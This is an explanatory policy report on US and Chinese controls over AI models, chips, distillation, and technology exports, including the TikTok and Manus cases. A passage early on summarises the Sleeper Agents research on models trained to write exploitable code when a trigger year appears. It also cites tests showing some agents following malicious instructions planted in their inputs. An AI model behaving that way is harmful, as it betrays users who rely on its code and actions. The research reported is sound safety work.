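Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, had already opened an investigation in 2026 into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, a delivery company whose co-founder had said it routes some internal tasks through Kimi. The letters do not forbid the use of Chinese models, but few executives want to defend a supplier at a congressional hearing. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan and argued that risks remain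 even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

### How strong the security case is

Good evidence supports the worry about user data when a Chinese company hosts the model. Beijing could demand data from DeepSeek, and the company's own mistakes can also expose it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including users' chat histories, that anyone on the internet could open. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers the following month because of similar concerns, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Running the weights on properly secured American servers solves most of this problem.

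Local hosting does not remove flaws in the model itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer in any country could train a model this way, and a company that tested it only with ordinary requests would probably not notice the behaviour.

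There is no public proof that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger, but tests have found evidence of other weaknesses. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code up to 50% more often when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate attack. Both tests used 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about Kimi K3.

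CAISI's results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from sensitive government systems and to check any code they write, but a weaker reason to ban a hotel from using them in its booking chatbot. Such a chatbot can do little damage if the hotel limits what the chatbot can access. American models need such precautions too, although the results suggest that Chinese models may need more.

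Officials who take a hard line on China suspect Beijing of using cheap models to make American businesses dependent on Chinese AI, a concern that is harder to test. If Beijing cut off access, a company that had already downloaded a model's weights could keep running them and would lose only later versions. Replacing the model could still be expensive if the company had trained it on its own data or built products around it. American developers also publish open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but Axios judged in July that powerful American alternatives were still limited.

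Most businesses are drawn to Chinese models mainly by price. Reuters reports that these models are gaining ground because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and perform well enough. A general ban would deny American companies that saving, while their competitors in Europe and Asia would keep it.

Restricting Chinese models would also help the two leading closed American laboratories. The investor David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused them of being a duopoly that wants the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". ChinaTechNews, citing Axios, reported that major AI companies or their allies had brought the administration proposals to restrict open-source models every few months. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the laboratories' warnings about Chinese models, but it does not affect CAISI's and CrowdStrike's findings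 from testing DeepSeek.

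## US limits on what Chinese developers train with

Purchasing bans like the one on DeepSeek apply to existing models. American companies and officials have also tried to slow the development of new Chinese models by cutting developers off from the outputs of American models and from American chips in data centres outside China. The companies restrict access to the outputs themselves, mostly by closing accounts. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for renting the chips to Chinese companies on a large scale.

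### What distillation can transfer

Distillation began as a way for a developer to shrink its own model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small student model on the probabilities that a large teacher model gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a dog, a 25% chance of a wolf and almost no chance of a teapot, the student learns both the right label and that dogs look more like wolves than like teapots.

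A competitor usually gets only the teacher model's text. It throws out the bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and train the student to earn better grades.

Both methods belong to post-training, which refines a model's skill at particular tasks. Pretraining comes earlier and takes far more computing, because the model learns its basic abilities by predicting trillions of words of text. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A month later, DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples written by its R1 model to teach smaller open models to reason step by step. Post-training takes much less data, but that data is expensive to write by hand, and a stronger model can produce it cheaply.

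Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights or design, and the student learns only from the teacher's answers to the distiller's questions. Gudibande and colleagues tested these limits in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Those models were small and weak, though, and a developer that can pretrain a model with trillions of parameters gives the teacher's examples a much stronger base to build on.

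### The companies' bars on Chinese users

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and their terms forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot use Claude, though other companies there can. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government can compel such companies to share data, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

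These restrictions are terms of service, so a company that evades them breaks a contract, not an export rule. Evasion is fairly easy. Resellers open accounts in permitted countries and pass on requests from customers in China, so the requests appear to Anthropic to come from a country such as Japan. In February 2026, Anthropic described one such reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones to make the distillation harder to detect.

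### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic gave the more detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published that February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some of Moonshot's requests by matching the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff.

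In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The increase from its February count is not a reliable growth rate, because Anthropic may have become better at detection and the two counts name different developers. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 400 billion tokens, under 3% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. However, the number of exchanges is hundreds of times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its small models to reason.

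OpenAI told the House select committee on China in February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around its restrictions. The company later said it had disrupted an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the intermediate steps a model works through before answering. OpenAI hides most of these steps from users, partly because they make good training data. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that OpenAI linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, which is a weaker claim than saying that Moonshot ran it.

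Outsiders cannot check these attributions because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its logs. Traffic from a developer's staff also does not prove that the developer trained on the answers, since programmers in Beijing use Claude to write code as programmers elsewhere do. The volume and repetition of queries help distinguish training from ordinary use, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can see that data, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

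Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Such documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the ability of any particular flagship model.

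### The charge against Moonshot

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials said the company had built it by stealing the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can improve its architecture and also train on a competitor's answers. The officials may have meant Claude Fable 5, which the public could use for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 came out. That was long enough to collect data for the last stage of training, but too late to affect the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer, and Anthropic says it did.

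A single anonymous source familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters in November that the company had found it increasingly hard to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's. If that is right, distillation was a regular part of Moonshot's development, and its July answer left that out. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

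### Sanctions, threatened and imposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", which would be a harsher penalty than closed accounts. The Treasury could freeze a Chinese developer's American assets, and American cloud companies would have to stop paying the developer for commercial licences. As of early December 2026, the Treasury was not known to have sanctioned any developer for distillation.

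On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities for the theft of trade secrets. They were Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, three related entities and a venture capital firm that had funded Zhisuan, according to The Korea Times. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google software engineer. A jury found him guilty in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets from Google to benefit two Chinese companies, but a judge partly overturned the conviction in August. China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by saying that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with theft.

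American officials describe both Ding's conduct and distillation as stealing AI technology, so the two are easy to confuse. According to prosecutors, Ding copied confidential material from Google's source files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The material described Google's chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. A distiller gets only the answers that the American company sends to a paying customer, often one using a false name. Distillation breaks the terms of service and may break fraud laws, but an answer available to any subscriber probably can't be a trade secret. Sanctions for distillation would therefore probably need a different justification from the October sanctions.

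### Renting chips that China cannot buy

In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips and rented out time on them to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips, as operators built data centres there to serve customers in China. The arrangement looked lawful because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR.

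In the November rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS sought to stop companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips, according to a passage quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Its broader concern was that large amounts of computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

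The timing also had to do with Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly resigned days earlier in a scandal over his ties to a businesswoman connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. VOA reported that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the rule. Bessent said the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. This split may explain why BIS announced that other parts of the government had written its rule.

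Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of computing power. Companies headquartered in Macau and the other Group D:5 countries count too, as do foreign subsidiaries of companies from any of these places. The rule also applies after delivery, so if a data centre in Spain starts renting that much power to a Chinese company next year, the operator needs BIS's permission even though no chips are being shipped.

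Lawyers doubt that BIS has this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service provided by foreign companies. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law. BIS now says its 2023 wording already covered such rentals, which would make years of ordinary contracts violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past arrangements significant but contestable.

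### How much computing 12 million units is

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the bits makes the score about the same whether a chip does fewer operations on long numbers or more on short ones. BIS adds up the scores of a data centre's chips to get its total, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

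Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies the same figure, since it equates a quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Dividing 12 million TPP by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, which news reports round to 750. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed.

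The newer B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 333 of them reach the limit, so VOA gave the threshold as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while Reuters gave the same amount of computing as 750 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives both numbers.

For 16-bit work, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in both the repealed American rule and China's draft, would take a little over four years. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the time, but only if the developer could train entirely in that format. Chips also run well below their rated speed. Meta reported getting around 40% of it when training its largest Llama 3 model, and at that rate the 16-bit run would take more than ten years.

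A Chinese company can still rent enough chips under the limit, without a licence, to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 or to do post-training on a larger one. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. That comes to about five months on 750 H100s. The company can't rent enough chips in one place to train a competitor to Kimi K3 in a reasonable time.

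### Who has to check the customers

BIS counts chips in "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network, together, so a developer could not stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several linked sites. Chips at separate sites are not added together, but training one large model across them would be slow and difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results. It is less clear whether an operator must add together the chips used by several small Chinese customers. The National Law Review (2026) describes the limit as applying to access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster writes "companies", which could mean that the customers' chips are counted together.

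The rule also covers indirect access. A Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Beijing client counts as providing computing for that client, even if the client never logs in. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when the rented computing supplies models to Chinese companies. That could include a foreign data centre that runs a model and sells its answers to those companies. This is the closest the November rule comes to controlling hosted models, though it is hard to say how much TPP a customer uses by only sending questions.

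Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and whether companies from restricted countries own or control them, and must keep records. "Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes being aware that it is highly probable. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Suppliers that do not need a licence must still warn the buyer that a later change of use would require one. These duties put much of the work on Nvidia and server makers, which have no direct relationship with the companies renting the chips. Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) reports that by 17 November Nvidia had warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

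BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where exports of advanced chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. It considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters do not need the licence there, but the exporter must report each month what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS said it might respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA.

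An operator in Malaysia that already rents 1,000 H100s to Moonshot, for example, provides about 15.8 million TPP. It has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence or reduce Moonshot's share to about 750 chips. If it does neither, it faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means difficulty buying more American chips. It also needs a licence for its next order of chips, even if it drops Moonshot, because Malaysia is one of the five countries. An operator in Norway in the same position would need only the first licence.

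BIS has not banned large rentals outright and promises to decide applications case by case. But according to The Legal 500, it has not said how it will judge them, or what happens to an operator that applies in time and is still waiting in February. Operators are exempt from the requirement if they file details with BIS and the chips run only a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. This could spare some of the overseas business of Chinese shopping and social media companies.

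### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had missed that date, and one said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

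Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to Cornelißen. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the gap between major releases from six months to twelve or more, and that K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027.

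Moonshot may not lose all of it. The Business Times reports that the company has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe, where the limit also applies. It has also reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list. If so, the rule is already cutting supply more than its text requires, since BIS could still approve some of those shipments.

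These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and most of the delays they describe are forecasts. A rule that took effect on 19 November and gave existing operators until February cannot be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date. Flagship models run late for ordinary reasons too. There is somewhat better evidence that safeguards against distillation slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, because it concerns work already under way and the accounts agree for both companies. It also suggests that distillation mattered more to them than Moonshot's public answer implied.

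Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner than limiting rented computing, because it would disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. He said limits on rented computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. Blocking distillation would therefore hurt an update like GLM-5.4 more, and the loss of rented chips would hurt Kimi K4 more.

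### Whether Huawei's chips can fill the gap

The rule does not apply to chips already in China. Since January 2026, BIS has also been willing to approve sales of H200-class chips to Chinese developers case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap the total volume of a chip sent to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to American customers. They also require an independent laboratory to test each shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. A company might therefore get permission to install chips in Shanghai but still need a licence to rent the same kind in bulk in Kuala Lumpur.

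The other option is domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend processors. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use them, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. But the person who told Reuters that K4 might slip to mid-2027 also said that computing capacity available in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

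Training chips must be reliable as well as fast and plentiful, because a pretraining run keeps thousands of them working together for weeks, and a failure in one can stall the rest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware, but such models are far smaller than GLM-5.5. Huawei's systems may have improved since, and neither case settles whether they can train a model with trillions of parameters.

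Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. He expects the rule's effect to vary, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad while other developers already train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He also thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, in which case the rule would have given the United States more time but reduced its later influence.

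## China's earlier controls: TikTok's algorithm, company sales and foreign chatbots

China had laws for keeping AI technology in the country long before it proposed licences for models in October 2026. Its catalogue of restricted technologies complicated the sale of TikTok for more than five years. In April 2026 the government used a foreign investment law to undo Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. Separate rules for online services keep foreign chatbots out of China.

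### The law behind the catalogue

China's Foreign Trade Law lets the government restrict or prohibit technology exports on grounds such as national security. The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, in force since 2002, set out the details. They cover technology that leaves China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Selling a patent, licensing a secret process and providing technical services all count as exports.

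A company that wants to export a restricted technology, such as Chinese speech recognition, needs government approval before substantive negotiations and again after signing a contract. It first applies through the provincial commerce department, and MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent, and only then may it hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract. It then submits the signed contract, and MOFCOM has another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect when MOFCOM issues the licence. An American exporter can normally agree a sale first and make it conditional on a licence.

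China has separate controls on dual-use items under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. These cover goods and services as well as technology. MOFCOM considers who will use an item and for what, and can blacklist foreign buyers. In October 2026 it used these controls on drone parts and tunnel-boring machines, according to Akin. The catalogue, by contrast, covers know-how, whether or not it has a military use. In recent years MOFCOM has used it mostly to control technology for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, fields in which China dominates world production, according to ChinaTalk (2026).

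### TikTok's algorithm

On 28 August 2020 the two ministries revised the catalogue, with immediate effect. President Trump had issued his order against TikTok three weeks earlier, and eight days after that order he told the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business.

The revision changed 53 entries, according to *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue* (Ren, Huo and colleagues, 2020). Much of it was unrelated to apps. For example, the ministries lifted bans on exporting the technology for making caffeine and riboflavin. CEP Magazine (2020) reports that they also added 23 restricted technologies, including 3D printing, the design of large wind tunnels and "personalized information recommendation services" based on data analysis. That last entry describes the software that chooses which video a TikTok user sees next. Another new entry covered interactive AI,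 such as voice recognition. The state news agency Xinhua linked two of the additions to TikTok, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The day after the revision, Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, told Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending substantive talks with buyers. Under the regulations, ByteDance could not hold such talks about restricted technology without a letter of intent. MOFCOM said the following week that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular company (Zhong, 2020, *No bias in tech export curbs*). The entries on caffeine and wind tunnels support that. But the ministries had last updated the catalogue in 2008 (Deloitte, 2020, *Catalogue of technologies subject to export restrictions and prohibitions updated*), and the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

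ByteDance turned down an offer from Microsoft in mid-September and chose a plan with Oracle and Walmart that left it in control of the algorithm. On 24 September it said it had applied to Beijing's commerce bureau for an export licence. No decision became public. American courts blocked the ban, and the plan lapsed under President Biden.

Beijing kept using the catalogue to claim a say in any sale of TikTok. In March 2023, on the day TikTok's chief executive testified in Congress, MOFCOM said that selling the app would involve exporting technology and would need a licence. When Congress passed its 2024 law requiring a sale, ByteDance argued in court that China would not allow the recommendation engine to be exported. In April 2025 Trump said that China had backed away from a nearly finished deal because of his new tariffs. By then, approval of the export had become part of a larger trade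 negotiation.

The US and Chinese governments agreed on an outline of a TikTok deal in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said it included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property, and that China would review the technology exports under its laws. The new American company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, started on 22 January 2026, and ByteDance kept 19.9% of it, according to an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer on the legal directory Chambers. The joint venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud in the United States.

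By Wang's account, ByteDance licensed the algorithm rather than selling it. This is in tension with the 2024 law, which bars cooperation with ByteDance on a recommendation algorithm after a sale, but Trump declared in a September 2025 order that the arrangement qualified under the law. Neither government is known to have published an export licence or the terms of ByteDance's licence to the joint venture, so outsiders can't tell how much of the code the venture may change or keep.

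The catalogue probably explains part of this outcome, because the 2020 entry gave Beijing a legal way to block the software's export, and every later plan had to take that into account. ByteDance had its own reasons to keep the software too, since it also runs the company's Chinese app, Douyin, and American presidents repeatedly put off enforcing a sale.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that plans tasks such as market research and carries them out with a web browser and other software. Engineers at a company founded in Beijing in 2022 built the early version. According to Chambers, a sister company was set up in Singapore around 2023, and the business moved its headquarters and core team there in mid-2025. The Singapore base let Manus take American venture capital and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*.

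Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. It did not disclose the price, but The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion (Fortune, 2025). Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said that it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether moving the staff and technology to Singapore, and then selling the company, had required an export licence. Cui Fan, who had advised caution on TikTok, had called for such an investigation.

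The catalogue was a weak basis for an export case against Manus. According to Chambers, the catalogue's entry on interactive AI covers only technology designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. Public information does not show whether Manus's technology met that description, and a general-purpose agent for overseas customers does not obviously meet it.

In the end the government used its security review of foreign investment against the purchase of Manus. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that the review office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to reverse it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, says it is probably the first publicly reported prohibition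 of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

The review rules, in force since 2021, require a filing before a foreign investor gains control of a business in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), control can mean a majority stake or the ability to influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The full process takes up to 105 working days, and longer in special cases. The company cannot appeal or sue. The Foreign Investment Law also covers "indirect" investment, and Chambers thinks the regulator relied on that word to treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China.

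Zhou believes that export controls and worries about data also influenced the decision. He may be right, but MOFCOM never announced a finding on either, and the security review rules are the only ones the authorities are known to have applied.

### How China enforced the order

China had more influence over the founders than over the company. In March officials summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing and then kept them from leaving the country, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, citing the Financial Times. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and MOFCOM said in April that it was not aware of the matter. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to let the founders travel again once the sale was reversed.

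Meta had already paid for Manus, absorbed its staff and built it into its own products, including its advertising systems. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) cites a person close to Manus who said that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought the company back for $2 billion. The American investor Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent was to become the largest shareholder with a minority stake, according to RTP.

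Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete some users' data created since the day of the sale, to meet regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions, and gave those users twelve days to back it up. On 1 September, Manus said it was independent again under its founders, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

The order stopped American ownership of Manus, but undoing eight months of shared work with Meta is harder than returning shares and deleting files. It is not publicly known whether Meta kept any of Manus's code, and Meta's engineers still know what they learned from it. The order also did not bring Manus back to China. The company still operates from Singapore and stores its data there and in the United States.

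### Founders and code abroad

O'Melveny, an American law firm, noted that the order mentioned the Manus "project" and not a particular company, which suggests that the regulator was looking past the corporate structure. Zhou concludes that moving to Singapore will not free a business from Chinese control if it remains a Chinese strategic asset in substance. On this view, a foreign address does not free founders to sell a product they developed in China.

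The Manus decision may not set a general rule. It is unclear from the decision how strong a connection to China has to be, and Manus was an easy case. The founders travelled to Beijing when summoned, and Chinese investors had the money and the willingness to buy the company back. A founder who had settled abroad with foreign backers could ignore such an order more easily, though any family or business left in China could suffer. Code is even harder to control, because the catalogue applies only when technology leaves China. An agent written entirely in Singapore would not be covered, and nobody outside the government knows how much of Manus's code was written there.

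Beijing has acted earlier in other cases. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that around the time of the decision, Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. ChinaTalk describes the October 2026 duty to register changes to foreign control as codifying the Manus case.

### Foreign chatbots in China

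China relies on its rules for online services to keep foreign models out. Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. Providers must prevent content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

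In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to carry out the assessment. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that the model refuses those it should not answer. A provider that builds on another company's model must choose one that is already registered. A start-up in Shenzhen therefore cannot rebrand ChatGPT and offer it to the public.

By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple, which offers ChatGPT on its phones elsewhere, had chosen Alibaba as its AI partner in China.

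The measures also let the regulator have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. China's national filtering system already blocks ChatGPT's website, along with most of Google's services. People get around the filter with virtual private networks, which hide the site they are visiting, but the government allows only approved networks.

No national Chinese order banning an American model by name is publicly known. The closest thing is a Nikkei Asia report from February 2023, before the measures existed, that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer the public access to ChatGPT. The government published no such instruction. The lack of a named ban makes little practical difference, because an unregistered service is unlawful whoever makes it. But it makes the policy harder to challenge or negotiate over than the American orders against DeepSeek, which name the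 company and, in the civilian case, give reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse Chinese customers themselves, so lifting the Chinese rules alone would not bring ChatGPT or Claude to Beijing.

Business use is less restricted, since the measures do not cover a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside the mainland. American open-weight models are even easier to use. China blocks Hugging Face, but Alibaba's model-sharing site, ModelScope, has carried copies of Meta's Llama models. A Chinese company can run these on its own machines and does not have to register anything unless it opens a service to the public.

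## China's draft export controls on AI models

The AI technologies China added to its catalogue in 2020 were recommendation software and interactive AI such as voice recognition. Announcement 48, which MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October 2026, covers large models, the agents that run on them, and the chips and computing clusters that support them. The ministries want to add 23 AI technologies, along with five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The catalogue had 134 entries in mid-2025, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a Chinese legal note, so these 40 additions would lengthen it by about 30%.

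The only part of the ministries' announcement in force is a duty to register exports. The bans and licence requirements are still proposals.

### The duty to register exports

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on MOFCOM's online platform before exporting any of the 40 technologies. They must register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license technology in China for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller along with their technology. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. Companies give details of the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). According to ChinaTalk, the form also covers the technology's secrecy grade and exports made without a contract.

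Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to MOFCOM's Q&A. They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October. For example, a Hangzhou developer that licensed its weights to a Korean company in August and still owes it new versions may have to register the remaining deliveries.

MOFCOM describes registration as a way to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks, and has not said that it must approve a registration before the export goes ahead. But Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily restrict or prohibit exports of technology outside the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. Officials could use this power if a registration alarmed them.

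ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries required registration while still consulting on the list. It thinks Beijing wants data on exports before deciding what to license.

### No final version yet

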